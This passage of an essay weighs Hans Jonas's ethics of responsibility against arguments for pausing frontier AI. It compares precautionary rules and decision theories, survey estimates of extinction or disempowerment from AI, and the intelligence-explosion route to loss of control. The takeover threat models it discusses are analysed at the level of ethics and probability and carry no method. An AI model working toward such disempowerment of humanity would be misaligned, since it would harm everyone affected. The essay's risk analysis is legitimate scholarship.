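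Henriques spends little time on the most important step in the argument, the one from this procedure to a pause. He writes that there is an "effective" possibility that AI will destroy humanity, and in the next sentence calls the danger merely possible. Elsewhere in the article, he says that the main danger from AI for now is to people's jobs, especially in intellectual and clerical work. On Jonas's terms, however, the mere possibility of destruction should be enough to justify a pause.

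Jonas would probably have agreed, since he wanted to rule out technical risks that put humanity's existence "even remotely" at stake. But he had another argument for this, that nobody may wager everything other people have, and Henriques does not use it. The priority of the bad prognosis is not enough to support Henriques's conclusion by itself. Somebody could listen *more* to the prophecy of doom, as Jonas recommends, give a remote disaster far more weight than its probability suggests, and still decide that the expected benefits were worth the risk. Only the argument against wagering rules out the risk regardless of the benefits.

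Henriques compares two possible mistakes. If the critics of AI are right and development continues, parents and their children die, and later generations are never born. If the believers in technology are right but governments impose an indefinite moratorium, he writes, the only result is a pause in technological development and in the competition between capitalists.

This is the most persuasive passage in the article, partly because it requires no philosophy. It also changes the kind of argument Henriques is making. Jonas asked what anybody has the right to stake, and the answer doesn't depend on how much we would lose by not gambling. Henriques asks which loss would be larger, so his conclusion depends on the claim that a delay would do little harm, which many opponents of a pause deny. The halt he defends could also do more harm than a delay alone. He mentions the airstrikes Yudkowsky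 proposed, but not the risk of nuclear war that Yudkowsky was prepared to accept along with them.

### Critics, enthusiasts and the "false symmetry"

The article's subtitle refers to a false symmetry between technophobes and technophiles. Henriques dislikes both words. Commentators quickly called Yudkowsky a technophobe or a Luddite, and "technophobe" is almost an insult, so anyone who accepts the label starts the debate on the defensive. He also thinks a debate between two such camps tends to go on forever, which benefits whoever is already in power. He prefers to borrow Kant's distinction between critics and dogmatists. In his use, critics have reservations about unrestrained technological development and want to limit it, while dogmatists think setting limits is utopian and resign themselves to unlimited growth.

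Henriques's case is better without his new labels. Someone who has studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is very small is an enthusiast without being dogmatic. Henriques himself thinks it utopian to expect limits, so he differs from the people he calls dogmatists only in refusing to resign himself. He says that one side has a clear advantage even on the usual division, and he supports this by comparing the two mistakes. To restore the symmetry, an enthusiast would have to show that a pause could also mean losing something irreplaceable, or that the danger is too remote to count.

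He takes care not to present Jonas as a technophobe. He notes that Jonas got that reputation in Brazil from an essay by the philosopher Gérard Lebrun, and he sides with the Jonas scholar Jelson Oliveira, who rejects it. On this reading, Jonas wanted conditions under which people could develop technology responsibly, without treating acceleration as an obligation in itself.

Henriques's own proposal is rather broader than this suggests. According to his abstract, people should curb "new technologies", not only AI, until they have enough data to dismiss the bad prognoses. This is milder than Yudkowsky's proposal in one respect, because it includes a condition for ending the halt. But taken literally, it would cover any new technology for which somebody has made a sufficiently frightening forecast.

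Henriques does not expect a pause to happen. One of his section headings promises to explain why Yudkowsky is right and why his warnings have led to almost nothing. He lists some effects that they may have had, together with other people's efforts:

- a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war
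- the departure from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, so that he could warn the public
- the first proposals and laws on AI in the United States, the European Union and China

Henriques considers all this very little compared with what Yudkowsky asked for. Companies are racing one another, and so are the United States and China. He quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who observes that people who suggest slowing down already sound childish because everyone assumes a rival would speed up. Klein adds that people then use this fatalism to justify going faster. Henriques ends by remarking that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than a brake on capital and technology.

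Henriques therefore argues that a pause would be right, without claiming that it is likely. Yudkowsky takes much the same position in TIME. This is consistent, since people often have duties that nobody expects them to fulfil, but it means Henriques has no advice for a government or company that accepts his argument while the others keep developing AI.

### Precaution without a prohibition

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, makes the argument closest to Henriques's but reaches a different conclusion. Klotz, who works at the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, questions whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the flexible, all-purpose intelligence of human beings, is worth having. Klotz starts from evolution, comparing horseshoe crabs, which have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence, with *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for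 about 300,000 years and has already invented several ways of destroying itself. Klotz suspects that this tendency is inherent in general intelligence, so even an AGI that did exactly what its developers intended might share it.

He then appeals to the precautionary principle. In his version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm. He cites Jonas's 1984 book for this, alongside the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is better known as a critic of the principle. Others had connected the principle with Jonas before Klotz did. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) begins by reporting that Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, in her preface to a collection of essays on Jonas's philosophy, credited him with formulating it.

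But Klotz's version is weaker than Jonas's. Klotz says that uncertainty is no excuse for waiting, whereas Jonas said that people should treat a possible catastrophe as though it were certain, so it is unsurprising that Klotz rejects a ban. He takes the principle to place the burden of proof on the people who want to build AGI, who must show that the risks are manageable. The 2023 letter also uses the word "manageable."

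This puts Klotz nearest to regulation, although when he states the principle he doesn't say whether developers may continue while they look for proof that the risks of AGI are manageable. They don't have that proof yet, so the new burden changes little if they may continue, and amounts to a conditional halt if they must wait. Klotz later mentions a moratorium, but it is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a ban, until at least 2050, on research that might create artificial consciousness. Metzinger's concern was that the machines would suffer, which is unrelated to Jonas's wager.

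### Jonas among the longtermists

Santos Moreta Reyes (2025), who teaches ethics in the Dominican Republic, starts from Jonas and takes the danger of extinction as seriously as Henriques does, but does not ask for a pause. *La última frontera de la filosofía* ("The Last Frontier of Philosophy") combines Jonas with two later philosophers, Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom. It takes from Jonas the duty to make sure that humanity has a future. Parfit supplies a way of thinking about that duty when today's policies also affect who will be born. If a careless energy policy leads to a climate disaster in two hundred years, the victims cannot complain that it made them worse off, because under another policy different people would have existed. Parfit therefore compares outcomes as wholes, without asking whether any particular person is worse off.

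Bostrom's work on existential risk then turns the duty into a list of priorities that includes AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The reasoning uses expected value. Suppose humanity could last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, each living eighty years. That makes about 100 trillion lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 100 million lives on average. Moreta Reyes thinks this kind of reasoning, known as longtermism, translates the abstract imperative of Jonas and Parfit into a practical programme.

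Recasting Jonas in longtermist terms loses much of his argument. Jonas refused to include humanity's existence in any calculation, while a longtermist does include it and could in principle approve a dangerous venture that lowered the total risk. Moreta Reyes also writes that an ethics of the distant future cannot aim only at preservation and must ask what kind of beings people want to become, whereas Jonas wanted to protect what human beings already are. The paper closes with a research agenda on justice between generations, decisions under deep uncertainty and the ethics of creating new kinds of beings. This agenda amounts to vigilance, and the duty Moreta Reyes takes from Jonas requires no more than that.

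### When the danger is gradual, or a matter of who decides

Armin Grunwald of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology applies Jonas to dangers that develop slowly. His lecture abstract, *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence"), starts from Jonas's view that the greatest ethical problem of technical progress lies in technology that works. Cars and power stations worked as intended, and people noticed their side effects only gradually. Jonas was thinking of environmental damage, and Grunwald extends the point to digital technology's gradual effects on democracy, social cohesion, the labour market, individuality and people's picture of what a human being is. These changes are hard to measure, and he discusses them in terms of precaution and responsibility without proposing a halt.

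This reading is at least as faithful to Jonas as Henriques's, and some of the effects on Grunwald's list concern the essence of humanity more than its existence. But it gives much less support to a pause on frontier AI, because most of the listed effects could come from systems people already use and would continue even if nobody trained a more powerful one.

In *Réflexion sur la responsabilité de l'IA* ("Reflection on the Responsibility of AI"), Basile Ngono and Roger Tambanga (2024), writing from Cameroon and Burkina Faso, argue that people cannot hand their responsibility over to machines, such as weapons that choose whom to kill or robot doctors that decide whom to treat. Legal responsibility concerns what a person has already done, whereas responsibility in Jonas's sense requires those who have power to limit it. Ngono and Tambanga think an AI could never meet that requirement. They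 conclude that the more successful AI becomes, the more responsibility human beings have. They regard self-improving superintelligence as science fiction, so the danger Henriques starts from plays no part in their argument.

*Hans Jonas on Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular essay in TheCollector, draws the modest lesson that people should consider the negative consequences of systems such as ChatGPT before welcoming them.

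Writers had been applying Jonas to AI for some years before anyone proposed the pause. In 2018 an article from FIfF, a German association of computer professionals who work for peace, drew on his heuristics of fear to discuss AI-based weapons. Such a weapon may be very useful to an arms manufacturer or to a regime that wants to kill dissidents, but its potential victims will judge it differently. In South Korea, 김 (2020) studied AI and human responsibility from Jonas's standpoint in a master's thesis, *인공지능기술과 인간의 책임 연구*.

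A writer who invokes "responsibility" is not necessarily drawing on Jonas. Sándor Karikó's 2026 essay in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava discusses what philosophers and developers owe the public in the age of AI without appealing to him. Elke Schwarz's *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), in Ethics & International Affairs, traces the word "responsibility" to Latin roots that suggest a promise one person gives in answer to another. Jonas's model of responsibility, by contrast, was the helpless newborn, who can promise nothing in return.

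The works since 2023 that do apply Jonas to AI compare as follows:

| Work | Borrowed from Jonas | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Henriques | The imperative, the heuristics of fear and the priority of the bad prognosis | Halt, until data rule out the bad prognoses |
| Klotz | Precaution under uncertainty | Closest to regulation: developers bear the burden of proof, but no ban |
| Moreta Reyes | The duty to secure a human future | Vigilance, through a research programme |
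| Grunwald | Attention to the side effects of technology that works | Vigilance |
| Ngono and Tambanga | Responsibility as a limit on power | Vigilance: people keep the responsibility |
| TheCollector | Attention to bad consequences before good ones | Vigilance |

None of them argues specifically for a slowdown, although Henriques wants to curb (*refrear*) new technologies, which could include slowing them. Writers who draw on Jonas also reach different conclusions. Henriques and Moreta Reyes both start from Jonas and the danger of extinction, but only Henriques calls for a halt, because he alone treats the mere possibility of extinction as sufficient reason for one.

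## Is a possible catastrophe enough to forbid an action?

The precautionary principle that governments have written into treaties would not require the halt Henriques wants. It bars them from using a lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, but it does not forbid every action that might end humanity. Jonas's ban does forbid such actions, and in most cases so does maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Expected value forbids them only if the probability of disaster is high enough. People can easily accept one of these rules and think they have accepted another, because all of them can lead to caution. The rules differ mainly in what a person has to know about probabilities to use them.

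### What the law requires

The countries around the North Sea put an early version of the principle into an international agreement in 1987, out of concern for their fisheries. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Like Klotz's version, it rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but it covers only cost-effective measures to protect the environment from serious or irreversible damage.

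This rule demands very little. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't justify this by appealing to scientific uncertainty. A government could say, for instance, that the measures were too expensive. Still, the rule excludes an excuse that regulators used to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where officials waited for proof of a link with lung disease and often got it too late to prevent severe damage.

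A stronger version came from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met to define the principle. They wrote that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and asked for a democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

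The Wingspread statement calls for precautionary measures, which need not mean a ban. Turner and Hartzell note that "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, or arranging in advance to repair it. Pausing a training run would be a way of abstaining, while alignment research tries to make the harm less likely. The statement does not specify which of these measures developers owe the public, although repair is no use against extinction.

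In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden use precaution to argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but cannot estimate, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction through AI in the third group and hold that precaution covers it too. They argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment, and that human rights law obliges states to protect life. Together, these principles would require states to act before scientists have settled how large the threat is.

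Druzin and colleagues' argument rests largely on the right to life, because the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle only stops states from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours, so a state could accept precaution in its environmental treaties and deny that it extends to AI. The duty they derive is a duty to regulate, which a state could fulfil without stopping any training runs. They defend precaution in general, and their conclusion is much milder than Jonas's.

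### Why Jonas's rule is a different one

Bertrand rejects the idea that Jonas simply formulated the legal precautionary principle. Jonas never used the German legal term for it, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, but wrote of *Vorsicht*, ordinary caution. In law, precaution is a way to manage particular risks, and officials moderate it by considering what the measures cost, whereas Jonas's imperative is an absolute duty to the future. Bertrand adds that in Jonas's ethics the probability of the worst case is "not decisive", and that its mere possibility is enough to forbid an action.

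Legal precautions are provisional, and officials are supposed to adjust them as scientists learn more. But Jonas thought that uncertainty about the distant effects of technology would never go away. If he is right, a pause that lasts as long as the uncertainty would never end. Henriques's halt has a condition for ending it, so on this point he is closer to the lawyers than to Jonas.

Bertrand considers the legal principle too weak for what is at stake, but finds it unclear how a democracy would put Jonas's alternative into practice. An official can defend a provisional restriction by citing the evidence so far. It would be much harder to defend a permanent restriction by arguing that a catastrophe is possible, at least if voters wanted what it prohibited.

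### Choosing with and without probabilities

Decision theorists distinguish three situations. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes of each option and how probable they are. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no precise probabilities, or none at all. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

Expected value applies in the first situation. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates it with a person choosing between music school and law school, who values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1 and failure in either career at 0. If the chance of success is 10 per cent in music and 99 per cent in law, music school has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and law school has one of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Music school has the slightly higher expected value, despite a 90 per cent chance of failure.

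Maximin only requires people to rank the outcomes from best to worst, without assigning probabilities, which makes it attractive when they know little else. But it is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the second is 99 per cent certain to yield 15.

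### Develop now or wait?

A small example with invented numbers shows how far the rules diverge. A government can let developers build a powerful AI now, or make them wait until they know how to build it safely. Human extinction is worth 0, waiting is worth 95 because the benefits arrive late, and going ahead is worth 100 if all goes well. Going ahead causes extinction with probability *p*, and we assume for now that waiting is perfectly safe.

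The expected value of going ahead is

100 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 100(1 − *p*)

and the value of waiting is 95. The two are equal when 100(1 − *p*) = 95, which gives *p* = 0.05. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, going ahead is worth 99 and the government should allow it. If the chance is 10 per cent, going ahead is worth only 90 and the government should make developers wait.

More generally, let *g* be what a success gains over waiting and *l* what extinction loses compared with waiting. The expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* and the expected loss is *pl*, so going ahead has the higher expected value only if *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). In the example this threshold is 5/(5 + 95), or 5 per cent. Somebody who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent might put the loss at 9,995, which would lower the threshold to one chance in 2,000. Maximizing expected value can therefore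 rule out an action because of a very small risk, but it can also recommend a reckless one. If a success were worth a million instead of 100, and waiting still 95, going ahead would have the higher expected value even with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction.

Under maximin, the value of *p* makes no difference. The worst outcome of going ahead is 0 and the worst outcome of waiting is 95, so the government should wait whether the chance of extinction is one in two or one in a billion. Jonas's ban also requires waiting whatever the value of *p*, but his reason is that going ahead risks everything for an improvement. He would not object to the option that yields 15 or 5, at least if neither outcome means ruin. His rule is therefore narrower than maximin, which applies to small losses as well as total ones.

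| Rule | What it requires people to know about *p* | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | That there is a serious threat; no figure | None, except that not knowing *p* is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | That there is a threat; no figure | Precautionary measures of some kind, with the burden of proof on developers |
| Expected value | A figure | Go ahead below 5 per cent, wait above it |
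| Maximin | Only that *p* is above zero | Wait |
| Jonas's ban | Only that *p* is above zero | Going ahead is forbidden |

Henriques's comparison of two mistakes follows another rule, minimax regret, which is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. If the AI would have been fatal, a government that allowed it has lost 95. If it would have been safe, a government that waited has lost 5. The rule therefore favors waiting, again whatever *p* is. Unlike maximin, it takes account of forgone benefits.

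Maximin and minimax regret can conflict. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Adding the chemical could end in −17, while doing nothing could end in −12 at worst, so maximin favours doing nothing. But if the chemical would have saved the lake, doing nothing turns out 7 worse than adding it, whereas adding it can turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing. Minimax regret therefore favours adding it. Hansson thinks that doing nothing is the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst case, but I suspect many people facing that choice would disagree.

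Buchak proposes a rule between expected value and maximin. Jonas wanted people to give more heed to the prophecy of doom, and Turner and Hartzell complain that he never says how much more. With Buchak's rule, one can specify how much. In a choice with two outcomes, a cautious person gives the better one less weight than its probability, for example the square of its probability, and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. In the AI example, going ahead is then worth 100(1 − *p*)², and the verdict switches when *p* is about 2.5 per cent instead of 5. With the tenth power instead of the square, it switches at about 0.5 per cent.

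Buchak argues that when people choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to climate policy and future generations, and it seems to apply to AI as well. She also shows that attitudes to risk matter most when people take a gamble only once and its outcomes differ greatly, as with the risk of extinction. But her rule still gives good outcomes some weight, so someone who accepts it gives priority to the bad prognosis, as Jonas does, without being committed to his ban.

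### Any imaginable doom

Suppose somebody claims that a new strain of wheat will end humanity through a chain of events that nobody can yet describe. Biologists know of no such chain, but they cannot prove that none exists. If a bare possibility of extinction is enough to forbid an action, farmers must not plant the new strain, or even the old one if somebody makes the same claim about it. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues more generally that, unless the principle includes some exception, any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit.

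Druzin and colleagues write that people generally agree the risk of extinction from AI is above zero. This is a weak basis for a duty, because the same is true of the wheat. The two cases differ because many people who work on AI take the danger seriously, as Druzin and colleagues also point out. But that is evidence about how likely the danger is, so anyone who relies on it is no longer arguing from possibility alone.

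The philosopher Neil Manson has identified a deeper problem than false alarms. According to Turner and Hartzell's account of his 2002 paper, every version of the precautionary principle combines a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge and a remedy. Manson calls the version that requires only a possibility of catastrophic damage the "catastrophe principle". He compares it with Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to become a Christian. The usual objection to Pascal is that other gods are possible too, including one who rewards people who believe only what the evidence supports and punishes those who believe out of fear. Manson makes the same objection to the catastrophe principle, since it is always possible that the precautions themselves will lead to catastrophe.

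A pause in AI development could conceivably delay a system that would have found a cure for a pandemic, and the pandemic could then kill everyone. However unlikely that is, if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid developing AI, it also forbids the pause.

Suppose that, in the invented example, waiting brings extinction with the same probability *p* as going ahead. Going ahead is now worth 100(1 − *p*) and waiting 95(1 − *p*), so expected value favours going ahead at every *p* below 1, because the risks are equal and going ahead has the larger benefit. Maximin no longer favours either option, since both have a worst outcome of 0. Jonas's ban forbids both options if it depends only on whether catastrophe is possible.

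Jonas's rule about prognoses doesn't help here, because it tells people to give a bad prognosis priority over a good one, and Manson sets one bad prognosis against another. Jonas rejected Pascal's reasoning about infinite gains, but that doesn't answer Manson, whose objection doesn't depend on infinity. The objection applies to any rule that treats all possible catastrophes alike, because people need a reason to take the catastrophe they want to prevent more seriously than the one that prevention might cause, and such a rule gives them none.

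Supporters of precaution can often supply such a reason. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller argues for precaution with reasoning parallel to Pascal's, hoping to convince people unmoved by ethical arguments. But Haller starts from models of global systems that predict a catastrophe if certain human activities continue. The models are uncertain, but nobody has a similar model for the wheat. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects the comparison for AI too, and whether it is right depends on how good the evidence of danger is.

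### Gardiner's four conditions

The best repair comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who proposed a "core" precautionary principle in 2006. He keeps maximin but limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's work on justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out:

- people cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure
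- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count

The guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, since there is little point in choosing the least bad option if it is also a disaster. Gardiner uses insurance as an example. People pay a premium they can afford because a fire could ruin them, and they care little about what else they could have bought with the money.

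These conditions rule out the silly cases. The choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5 no longer calls for maximin, because 5 is not unacceptable and most people would care a lot about getting 15. The wheat example fails the test of realism. A merely imagined pandemic also fails it and so cannot count against a pause, though a pandemic for which there was real evidence could.

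Applying the conditions to frontier AI also shows where people disagree. Extinction is clearly unacceptable. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* lists AI among the fields where people may be unable to assign probabilities, and describes maximin as a tempting response to such cases. But somebody who expects AI to cure the disease they are dying of will not agree that gains above the minimum matter little. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them. Jonas would have welcomed this interpretation, but it assumes much of what he was trying to show.

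Gardiner's principle is narrower than Jonas's ban because it applies only when people don't know the probabilities. Suppose scientists could reliably show that the chance of extinction in the invented example was one in a million. Gardiner's principle would no longer apply, and people could go back to expected value, which favours going ahead. Jonas's ban would still apply, because it forbids risking humanity's existence however small the chance of extinction.

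Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary. If people know nothing about the probabilities, they can treat all outcomes as equally likely and calculate the expected value, and in the cases Gardiner has in mind they will reach the same conclusion. They do in the invented example, where going ahead is worth 50 and waiting 95 if *p* is one half. But *p* is one half only because two outcomes were listed. If a third is added, in which the AI simply doesn't work, the chance of extinction falls to a third although nobody has learned anything. Hansson calls this sort of mistake the tuxedo fallacy, because people treat the unknown as if it were a casino, where the odds are known. Bognar's method also needs a test of realism at least as much as Gardiner's does, because without one it would give the wheat an even chance of killing everybody.

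Another critique, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), questions whether any single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation do so better. That may well be true of the word "precaution", but Martin Peterson's objection is more serious. He claims to have proved that no serious version of the precautionary principle is consistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* examines his attempt to make the principle precise. But his proof assumes that people can list all the outcomes, rank them and say at least which are likelier, and Gardiner's version of the principle is for people who cannot say which outcomes are likelier.

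Realism is the hardest condition to apply, because people must separate credible threats from fantasies without using probabilities. David Resnik, who defends a similar principle, suggests judging a threat as scientists judge a hypothesis they cannot yet test, by considering whether it is coherent, precise and simple, whether it explains anything, and whether something like it has happened before. People can apply these tests to a proposed route from a training run to a disaster before anyone estimates its probability. But Turner and Hartzell see a danger in setting the standard too high. The precautionary principle is meant for cases in which evidence is scarce, so requiring a lot of evidence would make it unusable in those cases.

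### Does Jonas need a threshold?

Jonas comes close to saying that a possible catastrophe is enough, since he ruled out risks that put humanity's existence "even remotely" at stake. But his rule concerns prognoses, and a prognosis is more than a story that nobody can disprove. Bertrand reports that Jonas called for a new science to describe the distant effects of technology. Jonas seems to have assumed that a prophecy of doom worth hearing would come with reasons, without saying how good they must be.

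Jonas does need a threshold of evidence, because without one his ban would forbid the pause as well as the training run. A follower of Jonas can require credible evidence that an action puts humanity at stake, and can still refuse to weigh that stake against any benefit. Similarly, a building inspector has to find a deep crack in a supporting wall before he closes a building, but once he finds one, he closes it regardless of how much rent it brings in.

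This gives up the words "even remotely", and it creates another problem. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that the exceptions people might add to the principle each violate some condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. A numerical threshold illustrates one difficulty. Suppose people ignore any chance of extinction below one in 10,000, and developers carry out a thousand independent training runs, each just under the limit. The rule would permit every run, even though together they carry a nearly 10 per cent chance of extinction. A threshold added to Jonas's ban therefore has to apply to the whole series of runs, because humanity has to survive all of them.

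## Do the risks of frontier AI meet Jonas's conditions?

With a threshold of evidence, Jonas's ban applies to frontier AI only if the danger meets three conditions. It must be realistic, even if nobody can say how probable it is. It must be irreversible. And it must threaten humanity's existence or essence, since Jonas allowed people to take smaller risks. Loss of control over a very capable AI system now probably meets the first condition, but there is much less evidence that it would lead to extinction. It is more plausible that people will gradually lose abilities to machines, but halting training would do little to prevent that.

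### How likely do researchers think it is?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

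The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous round. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts also tried two variants. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

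The median has doubled to 10 per cent, from 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a few of them moving from 5 to 10 can double the median. The mean rose only from 16.2 per cent in 2023 to 18.3 per cent.

The 2022 round also shows how rough the answers are. Grace (2022) reported a median of 5 per cent for extinction from AI in general, but 10 per cent, the figure Henriques cites, for extinction because humans fail to control AI. The second danger is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Grace attributes the discrepancy to different people answering the two questions and to the median falling close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent.

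Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round of the survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines could already outperform people at every task. The objection is fair for those questions, but the extinction question is only about future advances. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to critics in general that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

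The low response rate is a bigger worry, because people who fear AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Such selection can make a large difference. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent. But the AI Impacts invitation did not advertise a survey about extinction, and non-response cannot explain the whole result. Even on the absurd assumption that everyone who failed to answer would have said zero, the mean over all 19,874 invitations would be about 1.4 per cent.

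In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about a narrower event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1 and 10 per cent. Extinction within a five-year period would count as such a catastrophe, so a forecaster can't consistently give it a higher probability.

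The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered still smaller disasters. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, about one in eight thousand of those alive, or cost more than 100 billion dollars. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual.

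Some individuals give much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everybody dies because of AI smarter than humans at about 50 per cent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) repeats a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

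| Source | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | Median 10% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over a million deaths | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
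| Irving | Everybody dies | No date | About 50% |

None of these figures is a measured frequency, and they describe different events. The survey's answers on timing show how little we can rely on them, because respondents gave dates 56 years apart for two nearly identical events. They gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of all occupations being open to automation only by 2098.

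This unreliability makes the surveys poor evidence that the danger is real, but it also makes it hard to claim that anyone knows the probability is negligible. Gardiner's version of maximin is meant for cases where estimates are this unreliable. Still, enough researchers take the danger seriously to distinguish it from the imaginary wheat.

People can take the risk seriously without accepting Jonas's rule. In the same survey, 34 per cent of respondents were most hopeful about AI developing faster over the next five years, 29 per cent about the current speed and 34 per cent about a slower one. More than half put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, so many of them must be willing to tolerate a risk that Jonas would have forbidden.

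### Is there a believable route?

A threat is more credible if somebody can describe how it would come about. The route people discuss most begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which develop still better ones, faster each time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are co-authors, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people at AI companies are interested in the question too.

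By November 2026 there was some evidence on the early part of this process. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that progress there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from the models themselves. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence as proprietary. OpenAI then published richer data about its own work and found only a small increase in speed on a similar measure.

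AI development can speed up at first without leading to an explosion. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so in theory there would be infinitely many generations within two years. But if every generation takes at least a month because of training and testing, development settles at twelve generations a year, which would still be alarmingly fast but not a runaway. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this generation time as a neglected factor, and finds that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models had suggested. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

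*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers who work on automating AI research, at companies and universities, and found that they too were divided over the risks, the timing and whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which several governments supported, synthesizes existing research, so it does not add an independent estimate either.

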